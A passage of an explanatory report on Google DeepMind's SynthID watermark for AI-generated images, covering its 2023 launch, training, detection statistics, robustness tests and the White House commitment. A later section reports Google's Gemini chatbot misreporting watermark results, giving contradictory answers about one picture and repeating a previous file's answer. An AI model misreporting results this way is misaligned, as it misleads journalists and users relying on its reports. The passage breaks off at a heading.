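# Google DeepMind's Launch of SynthID Watermarking for Imagen Images, August 2023

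## What did Google release in August 2023?

On 29 August 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, released a beta version of SynthID. The tool adds an invisible watermark to the pixels of AI-generated images and can later check images for it. At launch, it covered only images from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. The project's two leaders, Gowal and Kohli (2023), wrote in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, the announcement on DeepMind's website, that the tool would go to "a limited number" of customers of Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building with AI models.

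The release coincided with Google Cloud Next, the company's annual customer event, in San Francisco. Chief executive Sundar Pichai spoke about SynthID in the opening keynote. Five weeks earlier, Google and six other companies had promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar systems for AI-generated content.

By then anyone could get a realistic picture in seconds from a short written prompt. The BBC's report on the launch, available in The Financial Gazette as *Google tests watermark to identify AI images*, said the popular generator Midjourney had more than 14.5 million users. Gowal and Kohli worried mainly that people could spread false information with such pictures, whether on purpose or by accident. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind unveils AI watermarking tool as political pressure mounts* (2023), governments were stepping up their demands for labels,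 and critics feared that deepfakes (realistic fabricated pictures or recordings) would manipulate upcoming elections. The Financial Gazette also reported that at the start of the year China had banned AI-generated images without watermarks.

### Visible marks, metadata and hidden watermarks

A label on a generated image gives its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made or changed. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025), the technical paper Google DeepMind published two years after the launch, stresses that provenance differs from general detection of AI-generated content. A general detector estimates whether a machine made any given picture. The paper argues that such detectors are less reliable, and that even a perfect one usually couldn't identify which model made the picture. SynthID is meant to do something narrower, which is to detect a mark that Google has put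 into its own images.

The oldest way to mark a picture is to put a logo or text on top of it. Gowal and Kohli objected that cropping removes a small mark in a corner, while a large one across the middle spoils the picture for creative or commercial use.

Metadata, such as an image's author and date, avoid the second problem because they are stored with the image file and leave the picture itself unchanged. A digital signature can be added to them to show whether anyone has changed the image since. The industry standard for signed provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* (2023) reported that, at the time of the launch, an Adobe-led consortium was also working on a way to record how an image was made and what happened to it afterwards.

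Users can delete an image's metadata by hand, and ordinary editing can remove it accidentally. A screenshot, for instance, copies the pixels but not the metadata. Gowal and colleagues describe accidental stripping as common and deliberate removal as trivial. In Google Cloud's product announcement, *Vertex AI extends enterprise-ready generative AI development with new models, tooling*, Vahdat and Yang (2023) also wrote that metadata can be stripped, and that existing methods like metadata can interfere with an image's quality. The criticism about quality applies more to visible marks than to metadata.

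An invisible watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so it stays with the image even when the metadata is lost. Gowal and colleagues trace the idea to work from the 1990s. Gowal and Kohli acknowledged that invisible watermarks already existed, but said that simple edits such as resizing could destroy some of them. A stronger signal is easier to detect after editing, but it is also easier to see. To address this tradeoff, Google DeepMind trained two neural networks together for SynthID, one to add the watermark and one to detect it.

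Gowal and Kohli presented the watermark as a companion to metadata, which can hold an author, a date and a record of edits. The check that Google launched in 2023 showed users only whether it had found the watermark.

### Who could use it, and on what terms

Google released SynthID to a small group of customers, though it did not say how many in its launch-day texts. Six weeks earlier Barkley (2023), in *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI*, had announced that Imagen's image generation was "generally available with an allowlist", which meant that customers needed approval through a Google sales representative. Some of these approved customers then received SynthID. The users Barkley named were the advertising group Omnicom, the marketing start-up Typeface, and merchants who made product photographs with a Google Shopping tool. To judge from these, the first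 images that could carry the watermark were mostly advertising and product pictures, rather than the kind of political fakes that had made labels a public issue.

Customers did not have to use the watermark. MIT Technology Review reported that users would generate images with Imagen "and then choose whether to add a watermark or not", a sentence reproduced in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Launches Watermarking Tool For AI-Generated Images* and beSpacific's *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI-generated images*. This limited what the tool could do against deception. Someone who meant to deceive could leave the watermark off, as Popular Science's *Google made an invisible watermark for AI-generated images* pointed out, or use a generator that had no watermark, which Axios thought likely. Popular Science saw the tool as useful for images that honest users make and other people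 later share without context. This seems right, since an advertiser's generated street scene can end up as "news" even if the advertiser lied to no one.

The checking half of the tool had the same limited audience. A newspaper reader or a social media moderator who came across a suspicious picture had no public checker to put it into. The Financial Gazette's text was therefore too generous when it told readers that Google's system would let people find out instantly whether a picture was real or machine-made. (It was also wrong about what the tool could establish, since a picture without the mark need not be real.)

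Google has since lifted these restrictions. Google Cloud announced that the watermark was generally available on Vertex AI around the time of Imagen 2, the model's successor. Customers had to choose the watermark in 2023, but by January 2026 Google Cloud's documentation described it as the default for Imagen models that support it. Google took longest to open checking to the public. It opened a verification portal in 2025 and tested it with journalists and other media professionals, and on 7 October 2026 Kohli (2026) announced a standalone platform in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use the platform to check images, video and audio from Google and from partners that include OpenAI and NVIDIA.

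### The three answers

A customer who submitted an image for checking in 2023 got one of three answers, each with its own symbol.

A green tick meant "Digital watermark detected". In the key to the display, Gowal and Kohli explained that this meant Imagen had likely generated the image. Their main text was slightly more careful and referred to "part of the image", which allows for a photograph with a generated element. The green tick was the most informative result because it pointed to a particular model, rather than only indicating that the image was machine-generated. It did not show whether the image was misleading or who had made it.

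A grey cross meant "Digital watermark not detected", and according to the key, the image was unlikely to come from Imagen. The cross did not indicate whether another company's model had made the image. A Midjourney picture and an untouched photograph would both get one, so a user could not take it as a sign of authenticity.

Even the narrower conclusion about Imagen depends on most Imagen images carrying the mark. At launch, customers could leave it off, and most Imagen customers may not have had access to it. Suppose a user checks 1,000 images, 100 of them from Imagen, half of those carry the watermark, and the tool never makes a mistake. The tool then shows the grey cross for 950 images, 50 of which are from Imagen. "Unlikely" is still accurate for these images, but the check has only lowered the probability that an image came from Imagen from 10% to about 5%. If every Imagen image had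 carried the mark, a grey cross would have ruled Imagen out. Popular Science added the condition that nobody had edited the image heavily enough to destroy the mark.

The yellow triangle, "Digital watermark possibly detected", meant that the image could be a generated one and that the user should treat it with caution. A middle answer is useful because the detector's scores for marked and unmarked images can overlap once people have edited them. With a single cut-off, every image in the overlap gets a definite answer, and some of those answers are wrong. Gowal and colleagues describe a procedure for the later system that compares an image's score with those of known marked and known unmarked examples, and abstains when the result is inconclusive. This limits both false positives and false negatives but leaves some images without a verdict. It is not known whether the 2023 beta worked the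 same way, as Google did not explain at the time what separated "possibly detected" from the other two answers.

### What Google claimed on launch day

Google described the release in at least five texts on 29 August, which would have given readers different impressions of it. They included the DeepMind post, the product announcement by Vahdat and Yang, the keynote by Pichai (2023), an overview by Google Cloud chief executive Kurian (2023) in *Welcome to Google Cloud Next ’23*, and a press release from Google Cloud (2023).

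| Text | Stage of release | Limit on access | Resistance to editing or tampering | Claim to be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and Kohli | "beta" | "limited number" of customers | "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations" | "first cloud provider" |
| Vahdat and Yang | "experimental" | none stated | "tamper resistant" | "first hyperscale cloud provider" |
| Pichai | "experimental preview" | "select customers" | none stated | "first cloud provider" |
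| Kurian | none stated | none stated | "difficult to tamper with" | "first hyperscale cloud provider" |
| Google Cloud | none stated | none stated | "difficult to tamper with" | none |

The labels for the stage of release mean much the same thing, but the statements about tampering differ. A watermark can be "tamper resistant" without being foolproof, and Vahdat and Yang qualified the claim by saying that the mark was very difficult to tamper with "without damaging the image". But tampering suggests a deliberate attempt to remove the mark, and none of the five texts reported a test against someone trying to do that. Gowal and Kohli wrote that internal testing had shown the tool to be accurate against "many common image manipulations", and they listed changes that happen to pictures in ordinary use, such as filters, colour changes and the lossy compression used for JPEG files. Google Cloud's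 wording therefore went further than anything the company had shown in public. Kohli was more guarded with the BBC. In the interview, which The Financial Gazette carried, he called this an "experimental launch" and said that the company needed people to use the system in order to learn how robust it was.

The claim to be first also depends on its wording. Pichai claimed it for offering watermarking and verification together, on images generated on the provider's own platform. The Google Cloud executives claimed it among "hyperscale" providers, those with the largest data centres, and Vahdat and Yang limited it to watermarks that are invisible and tamper resistant. The Financial Gazette reported that Alibaba was already watermarking pictures from Tongyi Wanxiang, its cloud division's text-to-image tool, but didn't say whether the marks were invisible or whether customers could check for them.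 It is therefore doubtful that Google was the first cloud provider to watermark generated images, but it may well have been the first to offer an invisible mark with a tool to check for it.

Outsiders had little they could use to test these claims. In the announcement, Gowal and Kohli gave no error rates, did not describe their test images, and did not link to a technical paper. They did show sample pictures, including a bear, a cow and an armadillo, each split by a line with the watermark on only one side and no obvious difference between the two. These samples are some evidence that the watermark is hard to see, but they don't show how well it can be detected. According to a note at the end of the post, the model behind the samples might also differ from the one on Vertex AI.

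The missing error rates matter most for the green tick. If the detector wrongly flagged one unmarked image in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%, and only ten images in a collection of 10,000 carried the watermark, it would flag about ten unmarked images. Even if it also found all ten marked ones, a green tick would be right only half the time. With a rate a hundred times lower, nearly every green tick would be right. Customers in August 2023 could not tell which rate was closer to the real one. Google DeepMind published detailed figures in October 2025, when Gowal and colleagues reported tests of SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, but they gave no separate results for the 2023 beta.

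## How does the watermark work?

On launch day, Google said little about how SynthID's two networks work. Gowal and Kohli wrote that the team had trained them on "a diverse set of images", and that one goal was to make the mark harder to see by visually aligning it with the original picture. MIT Technology Review explained, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced, that the first network takes an image and produces a nearly identical one with some pixels slightly changed, and the second looks for the pattern these changes form. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind might have a solution to the AI image problem* reported that DeepMind withheld the details to reduce the risk of attacks.

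Some of the ideas came from an older DeepMind project. *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (Hayes, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) described a watermark for images and sound that could survive editing. Two of its six authors, Jamie Hayes and Pushmeet Kohli, later worked on SynthID. The 2020 system had only one kind of trained network, the detector. To mark an image, a program adjusted the pixels in a few small steps until the detector responded strongly, changing no colour value by more than a fixed amount, for example 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

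Most of what is publicly known about SynthID comes from Google DeepMind's October 2025 technical paper. The paper describes the system as developed since the launch, so its details may not apply to the 2023 beta.

### From picture to score

Google DeepMind's researchers call the marking network the encoder and the detecting network the decoder. The encoder takes a finished image from a model such as Imagen and returns a copy that looks the same but has slightly different pixel values. The user receives this copy, and people may then crop it, compress it or put text over it. When someone submits a version for checking, the decoder computes a single score from its pixels. A higher score is stronger evidence of a watermark. The decoder doesn't need the original image or a record of the edits.

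The pattern depends on the image. If the encoder put the same pattern on every image, an attacker could copy it from a generated image onto a real photograph, which the decoder would then identify as AI-generated. The researchers therefore trained the encoder to produce patterns that are unlikely to work on other images.

### What the two networks learn

No programmer designs the pattern. It emerges from training, and the researchers write the goal of that training as follows:

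minimise over f and g:  E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ]

subject to:  d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

In this formula, x is an image, f is the encoder and g is the decoder, so f(x) is the marked copy. τ is a random edit, such as a crop or a change in brightness. The correct output is +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the decoder's output is. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. E is the average over images and edits. In the second line, d measures how different two images look to a person, and ε is the largest difference the researchers allow. Together, the two lines require the networks to make as few detection errors as possible on edited images while keeping the marked copy close enough to the original that people can't tell them apart.

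Training the encoder and decoder together lets each adapt to the other. The encoder can learn to use patterns that survive cropping and compression, and the decoder can learn to recognise what is left of them.

The formula simplifies the real task by drawing marked and unmarked images from the same collection. In practice, the encoder mostly receives generated images, while the decoder may receive any image. The researchers accepted this mismatch so that the watermark would also suit future models, and they correct for it when they set the detection threshold after training.

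The formula also defines success by average results, whereas Hayes and colleagues defined it by the hardest edit in a set. A decoder that handles 29 out of 30 kinds of edit perfectly and always fails on the last one would still find about 97% of the watermarks if all the edits were equally common, but anyone who knew about the last edit could remove the mark every time. The average is a reasonable goal for ordinary sharing, since people don't usually choose edits to defeat a watermark. Defending against deliberate attacks requires a worst-case version of the formula, and the researchers describe the training for that as largely unsolved.

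### Visibility, robustness and payload

The limit ε sets the balance between visibility and robustness, since a higher limit lets the encoder make a stronger mark.

The trade-off gets harder when the watermark also has to carry a payload, a message such as an identifier for the model or service that made the image. SynthID-O, the version for partners, can hide 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. The decoder has to recover every bit as well as detect the watermark. If each bit had a 99.9% chance of surviving an edit, and errors were independent, all 136 would survive about 87% of the time. At 99% per bit, that falls to about 25%. Google can add redundancy so that the message tolerates some errors, but this uses bits that could have carried other information.

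Google DeepMind's decoder detects the watermark and reads its message separately. One output indicates whether a watermark is present, and others give the individual bits of the message, so the decoder can still detect a watermark when the message is too damaged to read.

Larger images ease the trade-off because the encoder can make the mark fainter without reducing robustness or payload. But the researchers say they chose the resolution at which SynthID works for computational efficiency.

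### Why Google marks finished images

Google could instead have built the watermark into the generation process. Many image generators are diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture, and some watermarking methods hide a pattern in that noise. These methods can avoid any loss of quality, whereas a watermark that the encoder adds afterwards always alters the picture slightly and takes extra computing time. A watermark added afterwards may also be weaker against some attacks. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible image watermarks, found this type less robust than watermarks made during generation, which it recommended where an attacker can use AI to reconstruct the picture.

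Google accepted these drawbacks mainly because it wanted one watermark for all its models. A mark built into the generation process depends on the model's design, so Google would have needed to adapt it for each new generator, and a checker might have had to run a separate detector for each version. SynthID's encoder can mark any finished image, whichever model made it, and the payload can record the source. Some of the built-in methods also need to run the generation process backwards to find their mark. This is slow, which matters because Google expects to check images far more often than it marks them.

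The encoder works on a finished picture, which also makes testing easier because the team can compare the same picture with and without the watermark. With a built-in method, it is harder to tell whether a flaw comes from the watermark or the generator.

Later events support Google's choice of a watermark that isn't tied to Imagen's internal design, since other companies can more easily use it with their own models. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company now adds both SynthID and C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer API. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that the detector would "soon" work on Apple's models as well.

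Encoders are harder to replace than decoders. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but images marked by an old encoder stay in circulation, and the decoder must still recognise them. Those images also keep any weakness in the old encoder's watermark.

### From a score to an answer

The simplest way to turn a score into an answer is to report a watermark whenever the score is above a chosen threshold. Besides its false positive rate, such a detector has a true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked images it flags.

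Suppose a team tests 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags 990 of the marked images and 20 of the unmarked ones, for a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%. With a threshold of 8, it flags 950 marked images and one unmarked image, so the rates fall to 95% and 0.1%. Google DeepMind is mainly interested in false positive rates far below 1%, so it accepts some missed watermarks.

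The threshold should also be the same for all edits, because the person checking an image doesn't know how it was edited. The researchers write that earlier studies neglected this. If testers set different thresholds for cropped and compressed images, the detector looks more robust than it would be in use.

For deployment, Google DeepMind favours a method that replaces the raw score with a p-value. It took the method from Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The team first collects scores for a calibration set, a group of images that it knows to be unmarked and did not use in training. For a new image, it then calculates:

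p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (number of calibration images + 1)

If 4 of 999 unmarked calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. If the new image is also unmarked and comes from the same kind of source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 images, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top five. A system that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.005 or less will therefore wrongly flag 0.5% of such images on average. The p-value is not the probability that the new image is unmarked.

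The size of the calibration set limits how strict the system can be. With 999 images, p can't fall below 0.001, so a false positive rate of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 images.

Bates and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, while a company normally has just one. In the example, the actual false positive rate would lie between about 0.2% and 0.9% for nine out of ten calibration sets. A larger set narrows the range, and a company with as many images as Google should find it easy to build one. It is harder to make sure that the calibration images resemble those that people will submit. Google DeepMind suggests updating the set when necessary and including edited versions of the same image. Including edited versions could in theory double the error rate, though the researchers say they have never observed that.

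A second p-value makes a third answer possible. It compares the new image with known marked images and counts those that score as low or lower. A small value means that the score would be unusually low for a watermarked image. With a cut-off of 0.01 for both p-values, three invented images might come out like this:

| Image | p-value for "not watermarked" | p-value for "watermarked" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
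| A | 0.005 | 0.40 | watermark detected |
| B | 0.30 | 0.001 | no watermark detected |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | uncertain |

Image A would be unusual for an unmarked picture, and B would be unusual for a marked one. C could plausibly be either, so the system abstains. A stricter cut-off would make it abstain more often. Google has not said that it computed the three 2023 answers this way.

### Testing whether people can see the mark

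No practical measure perfectly captures d, the visible difference between images in the formula. Standard measures compare two images pixel by pixel or by structure, and can miss a small but obvious flaw. Google DeepMind uses them to compare versions of SynthID, but relies on people to judge whether the watermark is invisible.

During development, team members looked at the original and the marked copy side by side, in random order, and tried to pick the marked one. Guessing would be right half the time, and the team usually aimed for a result between 40% and 60%. The test was demanding because the team members could zoom in, knew what earlier watermarks had looked like, and had chosen many of the pictures because they were difficult to mark.

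Outside raters had a more realistic task because they saw only one version of an image, marked or unmarked, and looked for artifacts (visible flaws). For the published study of SynthID-O, the researchers generated 1,000 images in 25 categories, from logos to landscape photographs, and collected 5,000 ratings of marked versions and 5,000 of unmarked ones. They mixed in ten images with obvious flaws and excluded raters who spotted fewer than 70% of these.

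In such studies the team counts the watermark as invisible if the two groups show no statistically significant difference in artifacts. This is weaker than showing no difference at all. If raters reported flaws in 20% of the unmarked images, a study of this size could easily miss a true increase of one percentage point.

Some pictures are much harder to mark than others. Small changes are more noticeable on flat areas than on textured ones, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). An animal's fur can hide changes that would show up as blotches on a plain white background. Logos, smooth colour gradients and sparse drawings therefore give the encoder few places to hide a signal.

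Black-and-white images have a further problem. The eye is less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green, so the separate system in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) allows changes twice as large in blue. In a grey picture, a shift in blue alone would add a tint. This is probably one reason Google DeepMind's researchers found such images difficult, although they don't say whether SynthID treats the colours differently.

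If the encoder has to keep its mark invisible even on these images, it has to make weaker marks overall. The researchers therefore suggest not watermarking some of them, such as nearly uniform images. A checker would then find no mark in such an image even though Google's model made it.

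## How well does the watermark survive editing and removal?

At launch, Google claimed that the watermark survived filters, changes of colour or brightness, and lossy compression. Kohli told the press that it also survived cropping and resizing, according to ChannelNews' *Google Identifies AI Images Through Watermark Testing*. Axios reported that Google also said the method labelled images permanently, but Gowal and Kohli did not use that word in DeepMind's announcement.

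Google's evidence that the watermark survives editing came from unpublished internal tests. Axios reported that the launch was meant to validate that the marks persist without harming image quality, so Google was still testing the durability it advertised. There are still no error rates for the 2023 beta, and later tests are only indirect evidence about the launch claims because Google may have changed both the watermarking and detection networks since.

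### Google's own test

The most detailed figures are for SynthID-O, the version for partners. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and tested detection after 30 common edits. They chose photographs because they consider them the most likely source of misinformation. They applied each edit both at a strength picked at random from a set range and at its most severe setting. For each system, they set a single detection threshold at which it wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked images across the most severe edits.

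At random strengths, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked images, which means that it missed about 2 in 10,000. At full strength it detected 99.72% and missed about 28 in 10,000. The best of the seven rival models, Meta's Watermark Anything, reached 90.62% and 83.37%. The full-strength results differ greatly by type of edit:

| Type of edit at full strength | SynthID-O | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
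| Colour changes | 100% | 99.8% (StegaStamp) |
| Added noise | 99.96% | 100% (StegaStamp and Watermark Anything) |
| Text or logos on top | 100% | 100% (three models) |
| Quality loss, such as compression | 99.99% | 100% (StegaStamp) |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 99.97% | 76.04% (Watermark Anything) |
| Combinations of edits | 98.06% | 55.96% (Watermark Anything) |

The edits that Gowal and Kohli named in 2023 (filters, colours and compression) are among the easier tests, where at least one rival did about as well as SynthID-O. This makes the launch claims plausible but can't confirm them for the beta. SynthID-O's main advantage was on spatial changes and combinations of edits. Combinations matter because someone sharing a picture may crop it, add a caption and upload it to a site that compresses it.

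The researchers also had outside raters look for visible flaws in the rivals' images, as they had for SynthID-O. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws and StegaStamp, a system from 2020, the most. A company selling image generation would be unlikely to accept that many flaws in exchange for StegaStamp's perfect scores in the table.

Google ran both tests on its own system, and some of its choices probably helped SynthID-O. Its researchers drew up and tuned the list of edits while developing SynthID, and they criticise earlier projects for overlooking simple changes such as small rotations and flips. Rivals may have scored badly on spatial changes partly because their developers never trained them to withstand those changes. A partner choosing a watermark would still want the one that survives rotation, but the gap in scores is weaker evidence about the underlying methods than it seems.

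"Worst-case" also covers only edits within the ranges the researchers chose, which left the picture in reasonable condition and kept its meaning. An edit outside these ranges could do more damage to the watermark. Even within a range, the most severe setting isn't always the hardest for a detector. According to the paper, a small rotation can confuse a neural network more than a quarter turn.

The detection test used photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, while the quality test used generated pictures at 1536 by 1536. Only the quality test included logos, sparse drawings and other images that are difficult to mark invisibly. The researchers warn that the watermark can be fragile in such images, so a company that mostly generates logos shouldn't expect the detection rates that Google measured on photographs.

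After editing, the payload was harder to recover than the watermark was to detect. With combined edits at full strength, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 bits were wrong in an average image. At random strengths, across all edits, it read 99.59% correctly, an average of less than one wrong bit per image. The test used no error correction, so a deployed system might do better.

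### How far to trust a flag

As with the green tick in 2023, the chance that a flag is right depends partly on how many of the checked images carry a watermark. Suppose a system checks a million images, detects 99.98% of the marked ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

| Share of images with a watermark | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,900 | 500 | 99.9% |
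| 1% | 9,998 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 999 | about 50% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The first row may roughly fit a fact-checker who examines only suspicious pictures, while one of the others could fit a social network that scans every upload. Google DeepMind expects automatic checks of most content shared on the web, so the lower rows matter to its plans. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 99% of the flags in the second row would be correct, though the paper doesn't report how many more watermarks the stricter threshold would miss.

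Google has not published the rates for its public checker either. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy figures in the portal's documents. The portal's FAQ acknowledges that "in very rare cases" the system can flag unwatermarked content. Rijo also reports Google's figure of a million verification requests a day across its products. If half of the files had no watermark and the false positive rate were 0.1%, users would get 500 false flags a day. The true number may be much lower, but even very rare errors would occur regularly at that volume.

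Some of these errors may already have affected public figures. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Their denials don't prove the detector wrong, since a staff member could have retouched a photograph with an AI tool without mentioning it. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests it accepted at least part of the criticism.

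### Results in everyday use

The watermark has survived online sharing at least some of the time. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed spread online. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the image, even though people had taken screenshots of it. The French article *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner* also describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression.

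Successes like this show that the watermark can survive, but not how often. If sharing had destroyed the mark in the McConnell picture, Snopes would have seen only a negative result, and nobody would have counted it as a failure of SynthID. To measure the failure rate, testers need images they know were watermarked.

Outsiders who ran their own checks mostly faced a different problem, inconsistent answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Until Google opened the portal to everyone, it directed the public to Gemini, which contacts the detector and reports the result in its own words. In January 2026, reporters used it to check a picture the White House had posted of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to show her crying during her arrest. According to their article in The Intercept, *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), Gemini first said that SynthID had found signs of Google's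 AI in both the posted file and a cropped, re-encoded copy. When they asked again, it called the picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. The third time, it said that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the image.

A Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the first answer. With no other easy way to check for the watermark, the reporters couldn't tell whether the detector had first given a false positive or later missed a real watermark. Gemini may instead have misreported a correct result. The case is therefore good evidence that a user could not rely on a single answer from Gemini, but it shows little about the watermark itself.

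Six months later, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described a clearer fault. Schenk tested Gemini with a generated image and video of a robot and a real photograph and video of a person, uploading a real and a generated file to the same chat in different orders and asking about the watermark each time. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It therefore reported a watermark in a real photograph that followed a generated image, and no watermark in a generated image that followed a real photograph.

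Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. The fault seems to have been in how the chatbot handled results, so it is little evidence of whether the decoder works. It also doesn't explain The Intercept's experience, since Gemini had given different answers about the same picture. For a journalist on deadline, however, a reporting error has the same effect as a bad detector. Google's benchmark could not have caught either problem because it tested the decoder without a chatbot in between.

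A broader test came in August 2026, when new rules in California and the EU began requiring AI companies to offer detection tools. The publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at thirteen companies, including Google, and ran 243 tests. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator. These results describe the group and don't measure SynthID's own performance, but they show why detection rates from a company's own laboratory need outside checks.

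Notebookcheck's *The 'Nano Banana Pro' experiment*, published in January 2026, tested six general AI-image detectors on an image from Google's Nano Banana Pro model. After some photo editing, none of the detectors gave more than a 5% probability that AI had made the image. These detectors don't look for SynthID, so the result is not evidence that editing removed the watermark.

When Google extended SynthID to an AI editing tool in Google Photos, it warned in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits might be too small to label and detect, such as a new colour for a small flower in the background. Even an edit that small can be important, since changing a number on a sign may affect fewer pixels than recolouring the flower but alter the meaning of the whole photograph.

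Unlike the 2023 beta, the public portal has only two answers, "detected" and "not detected". According to its FAQ, "not detected" means that the system found no confident signal, so this answer probably now covers borderline images that might have received the yellow triangle in the beta. This makes a positive answer more trustworthy but a negative one less informative. In the FAQ, Google advises users to upload the best-quality copy they can find and to look for other evidence before they decide.

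### Deliberate removal and forgery

Good results on ordinary edits are weak evidence that the watermark survives deliberate removal, because an attacker can keep trying changes until the detector fails. Gowal and colleagues treat the two cases separately, and the detection rates they report are for ordinary edits.

The researchers write that perfect security is impossible, and that they focused on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. Attackers have an advantage because Google must keep its watermark invisible, while an attacker may accept a slightly damaged picture. Stronger defences also tend to make the watermark more visible or less reliable in ordinary use. Google DeepMind therefore aims to stop attackers with limited information and computing power from succeeding on a large scale, but does not promise to stop a determined expert with full access to the networks.

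The marketing news site PPC Land reported that an independent developer claimed in March 2026 to have found ways to forge the watermark and to weaken it without visibly changing the image. The site also reported that nobody had independently replicated the work.

Forgery, or putting a false mark on a real image, may be a more serious threat than removal, though removal gets more attention. Removing a SynthID mark gives a deceiver an unmarked AI-generated picture, which is also available from any generator that doesn't use SynthID. It is harder to find another way to get a positive result from Google's own tool for a genuine photograph. A forged result can do more damage when people trust the tool more. For example, a politician caught on camera could cite the result to dismiss the picture as AI-generated.

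Besides making each pattern depend on its image, the researchers explored a second defence against forgery. The company would store a compact fingerprint of every image it generates, and a checker would accept a watermark as genuine only if the payload was correct and the image matched a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged watermark should fail the fingerprint check. But storage costs and false matches grow with the collection, so the company would eventually have to delete old fingerprints, and the images they belonged to would lose this protection.

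A public checker helps journalists, but attackers can also use it to test whether an attack has worked. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one protection. Rijo reported that Google's portal sets a daily limit for each user and bans bulk checking by software. The 2023 beta had less need of such rules because only selected customers could check images.

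## Did the launch meet the White House commitment, and how was it received?

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Google, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about AI. The fifth was to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would develop "robust mechanisms" for this, using provenance data, watermarks or both, and build tools to check whether their own systems had made a particular file. Each mark should identify the model or service that made the content, but not necessarily the user. The companies also pledged to work with each other and with standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

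The promise didn't cover text, or content that a company designs to be recognisable as its AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It also left out sounds and pictures that people can easily tell from reality, so a generated cartoon might need no watermark. The promise was about content like Imagen's photorealistic pictures, but it probably didn't cover Imagen itself.

### Did the promise cover Imagen?

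The companies limited the fifth promise to publicly available systems that were "within scope" and that they introduced after developing their watermark. To be in scope, a model had to be more powerful overall than any already released. For image generation, the White House gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as an example of a model to beat.

Imagen seems to fail both conditions. Google Cloud had opened it to approved customers earlier that July, so it was already a released model and could not be more powerful than every released model. It also came out before SynthID. One could argue that a product restricted to approved customers had not really been released. The answer would then depend on whether Imagen was more powerful than its rivals, and the White House did not say how to measure that. Popular Science described Imagen as "DALL-E 2-like", which suggests that the two had similar abilities.

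Read literally, then, the promise did not require Google to watermark any Imagen pictures in August 2023. Google could offer SynthID to a few customers, and let them leave the mark off, without breaking the promise. But this reading makes the promise much weaker than it sounded. The White House's introduction to the document described a duty to make it "easy for users to tell" whether content was original, altered or AI-generated. Yet the promise covered none of the generators that people could use to make fake pictures on the day it was announced.

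The commitment is also unclear about which later models it covers. If the "current industry frontier" meant the best models of July 2023, the promise would cover most major image generators released since then. If the frontier moves with each release, a company could leave the watermark out of a new model that was better than its last one but worse than a rival's.

The White House changed this clause in September 2023, when it published *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) for eight more companies, but Google had signed the July version. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version compared each model with the most advanced one from the same company. Under that wording, a better successor to a company's most advanced model would be covered whatever its rivals had released.

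The fifth promise had no deadline either. It applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, so a company that took longer would have fewer systems to mark. Google deserves credit for releasing SynthID quickly, since the wording gave it a reason to wait.

### Who linked SynthID to the promise?

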